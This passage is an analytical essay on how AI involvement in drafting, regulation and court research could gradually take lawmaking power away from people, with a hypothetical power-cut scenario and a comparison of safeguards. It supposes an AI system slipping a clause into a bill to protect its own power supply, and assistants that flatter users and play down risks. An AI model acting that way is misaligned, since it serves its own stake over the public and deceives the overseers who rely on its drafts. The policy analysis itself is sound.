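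A human faction, such as a company or a ruling party, could also use AI systems it controls to get the laws it wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, considers this much more likely than a loss of power by all humans. It argues that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the people who run governments and AI companies will have truthful advisers to warn them that they are losing control, and will be few enough to agree on a response. The rest of the population could still lose its influence. The critique's guess is that a loss of power by all humans, despite reliable AI, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

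The figure is only a guess, but the reasoning fits lawmaking well because formal authority over the law belongs to identifiable people. A president with an honest account of a bill is unlikely to sign away the presidency by accident. The reasoning is weaker if customers don't want honest AI. The critique itself describes a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Legislators might prefer such assistants too.

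### A duty to stay out of politics

The first premise is true almost by definition. *Law-Following AI* expects law-following systems to track changes in the law, so they would obey a harmful amendment once it took effect. One remedy is to add a legal duty not to seek political influence. While that duty was in force, a law-following AI would refuse to lobby for its repeal, which would help protect against a system with political aims.

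The duty would do little about drift, because an assistant that answers a minister's question about a bill has influence without seeking it. A ban broad enough to cover such answers would also stop a tenants' association from using software to understand a housing bill. People could also campaign to repeal the duty, and if they succeeded, the system would be free to lobby.

A developer could instead train the duty into the system, where no repeal would affect it. Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution of January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a rule could in principle require every AI model's constitution to include a section that takes precedence over the rest. A fixed constraint would survive good amendments to the law as well as bad ones. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to company values mainly because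 elected representatives make the law, and that reason is weaker if whoever writes the constraint decides what AI may do in politics.

Kolt also considers systems that take what Hart called the "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct. Such a system might respect a law's purpose and decline to exploit a loophole. But this commitment does not depend on a law's content, so the system would have the same reason to respect a properly enacted amendment that took power away from people.

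*Law-Following AI* suggests that a system unsure of its legal duties might predict how a court would rule, but should not count on its own ability to change the ruling by bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Those acts are crimes, but a persuasive brief or a research tool that judges trust can change a ruling lawfully.

### Laws that depend on who wrote them

The second premise describes current law in most places, but lawmakers and voters could change it, as Krell's proposed amendment would in California. *Law-Following AI* suggests that courts could set aside regulatory directives that come largely from AI henchmen, meaning systems that break the law for their users. Such a rule would not affect a directive from a system that had obeyed every law.

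Extending the idea to lawful AI influence would create perverse incentives. Suppose courts could strike down any statute whose text came mostly from AI. A company fined for pollution would search the drafting records for evidence that AI wrote most of the statute. Offices that kept honest records would lose more of their laws than offices that kept none, so legislators would hide their use of AI. Everyone else would be less sure which statutes were valid.

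Limits on what a law may contain avoid this problem. Germany's ban on constitutional amendments that abandon popular sovereignty applies whether a person or an AI system proposes the change. It could stop an open transfer of lawmaking power to AI, but not an accumulation of small clauses, none of which amends the constitution.

### Human sign-off as a veto

The third premise covers some practices that are lawful now, such as AI drafting, and others that would need new law, such as votes for digital minds. Human lawmakers would have to approve the new law, and people sign the bills and rulings that AI helps write. If a person can refuse at every stage, AI may have influence, but people keep the final decision.

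This answer works better for conspicuous changes than for details. A legislator who notices that a bill abolishes elections will probably vote against it. But suppose a bill contains 200 choices, two of them harmful, and staff have time to examine 20 chosen at random. They will miss both harmful choices about 81% of the time. Real staff look first at whatever seems important, so they will do better than this on clauses that look dangerous and worse on clauses that look routine.

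AI can also help with checking. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) prefer that legislators use a trustworthy AI tool under their exclusive control, rather than a lobbyist, to help turn their principles into legal text. Such a tool could examine all 200 choices. A veto is therefore most useful to a legislator who has a checking tool that does not share the drafting system's tendencies and enough time to act on its warnings.

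### Whether the influence is hard to withdraw

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out a causal chain for the fourth premise. Human deliberation looks inefficient next to fast software, so institutions cut it and delegate more to the software. People then lose their skills through disuse, until nobody can challenge the software well enough to take the work back.

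The evidence from lawmaking is mixed. The US House's drafting office has hired many more attorneys, but their average experience has fallen. The Department of Transportation was losing attorneys while it planned to draft rules with Gemini. It isn't clear that AI caused either change, but the loss of attorneys would make it harder for the department to return to drafting without AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A parliament's dependence on AI for drafting does not by itself show that it has permanently lost its lawmaking power, because it might still be able to change suppliers or hire lawyers.

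Jedlička (2026) makes the fullest sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it and sometimes reverse its course. In lawmaking, for example, legislators in 12 American states have already introduced bills against AI personality, and Judge Neals put in writing his chambers' ban on using AI for research and drafting after an opinion included invented quotations.

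Jedlička goes too far in claiming that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, since they discuss several corrective forces and argue that these could backfire. For instance, a state could tax AI companies and support people who have lost their wages. Those people would then rely on the state for income, even though it no longer depended on them. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in and emotional attachment, both of which could make AI harder to remove. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable, but it does not show that the opposition would succeed.

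*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That is reassuring if the harm becomes visible while it is still easy to correct.

### Elections, police and soldiers

One objection to the fifth premise is that a law that badly hurts most people has to survive the next election, and police officers and soldiers may refuse to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the possibility of refusal has restrained even dictatorships, which need people to staff their security forces. They expect AI to weaken this restraint by automating those forces and predicting unrest before it spreads.

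Automated police designed to follow the law would refuse a government's unlawful order. But an order could be lawful under a properly amended statute. A human officer might still refuse it on moral grounds, while a duty to obey the law would not by itself lead an AI system to do so. *Law-Following AI* leaves room for AI systems to reason morally as well.

Automated enforcement could also make bad laws harder to change. People sometimes break a law they think is unjust to challenge it, and they often escape punishment because the police miss most minor offences. Kolt warns that AI enforcement could punish these people before a court hears their challenge.

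The fifth premise therefore depends at least as much on who controls elections and public force as on who drafts the laws. As long as people control both, a law that openly harms the majority is unlikely to last. A law that harms a minority, or harms everyone slightly, would meet much less resistance.

### A sequence in which every step is legal

Suppose a legislator in an American state that is short of electricity asks an AI system to draft a bill on power cuts. The draft lists "large computing facilities" with hospitals and waterworks among the customers who lose power last. Nobody asked for this addition or questions it, and the bill passes.

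The statute requires the state's utility commission to keep the list up to date. The commission has an AI system revise it every month, and each revision takes effect unless a commissioner objects within 14 days. The state's courts allow this because the commission keeps control. The system gradually adds more data centres to the list, so homes bear more of the cuts.

During a heatwave, one neighbourhood loses power for nine hours while the data centre beside it stays on. A resident sues, arguing that the list should cover only facilities that people need to survive. The judge consults an AI research tool built on the same model as the drafting system. The tool supports the commission's reading and cites two years of monthly lists as established practice. The judge agrees, and so does the appeals court.

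Another legislator then introduces a bill to protect homes. Several colleagues ask their AI assistants for a neutral briefing. The assistants accurately report that the courts have upheld the list and that computing companies might leave the state, and they advise against the bill. The companies also use software to find thousands of employees and customers who agree to write to the legislature. The bill dies in committee.

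By this time the companies pay a fifth of the state's taxes. To keep them, the legislature approves 20-year contracts that guarantee their place on the list. A later legislature could break the contracts, but it might have to pay compensation.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | What stopping it would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft bill | An aide or attorney who questioned the phrase | About an hour |
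| Monthly lists | A commissioner who objected | Engineers to check each list, and some delay |
| Court ruling | A judge who studied the statute before consulting the tool | A few days' work |
| Failed repeal | A committee chair who held a hearing with independent engineers | Several weeks, and a dispute with large employers |
| Contracts | Legislators who voted no | Up to a fifth of the state's tax revenue |

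Each use of AI helped justify the next. The bill created the category that the commission used, the commission's lists became evidence in court, and the ruling became an argument against repeal. An official who investigated late in the process would have found plenty of support for the companies' position, but much of it began as AI output that no one had examined.

As with the clause about rural clinics, the bill's wording would be the same whether the phrase was an accident, an AI company's choice or an AI system's attempt to protect its own power supply. If it was an accident, nobody had a reason to defend it until the companies began to benefit from it.

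Real politics could break this sequence at several points. A nine-hour power cut in a heatwave tends to bring reporters and angry voters, as Jedlička's criticism would predict. Even after the contracts, voters could elect a legislature willing to pay for a change. They would have lost easy control over only one subject. Losing lawmaking power altogether would require something similar to happen in many areas of law at once, while people became less able to notice it or to afford the remedy.

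### What safeguards would change

Most of the available safeguards would affect only part of this sequence, and some are easy to remove.

| Safeguard | Where it could break the sequence | How lawmakers or officials could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Draft bill, court ruling, failed repeal | Ordinary law, or a change to a chamber's or court's rules |
| Independent human drafting staff | Draft bill | A budget cut |
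| Several AI models | Draft bill, court ruling, failed repeal | A purchasing decision |
| Limits on delegation | Monthly lists | Ordinary law if the limit is in a statute, an amendment if it is in the constitution |
| Human-only offices | None of these steps | An amendment for the US Congress, an ordinary Act for Britain's Parliament |

Requiring offices to keep and publish their prompts and first drafts would be more useful than requiring a notice that AI helped write a bill. A notice would not draw attention to three words in the bill, and people would soon ignore it if most bills carried one. With the prompts and drafts, the resident's lawyer could show that no legislator had asked for the phrase. Some judges would give this little weight because they look only at the enacted text, but a reporter or a political opponent could use it before the bill passed.

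Independent drafting staff could act when correction was easiest. An attorney who asked the legislator which customers the bill should protect might have removed the phrase in an hour. Such review requires enough attorneys for the number of bills, and a legislature can cut their budget without repealing anything.

Using several models helps if their errors are independent. If each of three models had a one-in-five chance of accepting the phrase without comment, all three would accept it less than 1% of the time. But if they had all learned the phrase from the same older statutes, the chance could be close to one in five. Schneier and Sanders are particularly concerned about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary. A public model is an alternative, and the French government has built one to help its parliament consider amendments. This reduces dependence on AI companies,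 but it gives the government influence over a tool used by parliament, which is supposed to check the government.

A limit on delegation could require the commissioners to approve each list and give their reasons. New lists would no longer take effect just because nobody objected, although busy commissioners might still sign without reading. *Law-Following AI* proposes a comparable check on courts: a panel of federal district judges, chosen at random from around the country, would be the first to hear any dispute about the law that governs law-following AI. A panel would reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views, but it would offer little protection if all its members relied on the same research tool.

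Reserving offices for humans would not have changed the sequence, because every official in it was already human. The rule is still valuable because it keeps formal authority with people who could reverse the earlier steps. It would also stop a bloc of AI voters or legislators from preventing a repeal, a danger that would grow quickly if digital minds could copy themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Because the limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits, people have an incentive to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. These pressures are a serious problem for the commission, since computing companies might move to a state with fewer checks, but much less of a problem for drafting staff, who cost little compared with the laws they work on.

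A legislature can repeal a statutory safeguard by passing another ordinary statute, perhaps one that AI drafted. Putting the safeguard in a state constitution would protect it better, but would also make a badly designed rule harder to fix. An expiry date on the AI's authority would avoid this difficulty. If the commission's power to use automatic lists had ended after three years, the legislature would have had to vote to continue it, and supporters of the lists would have had to defend them before the state signed any 20-year contract.
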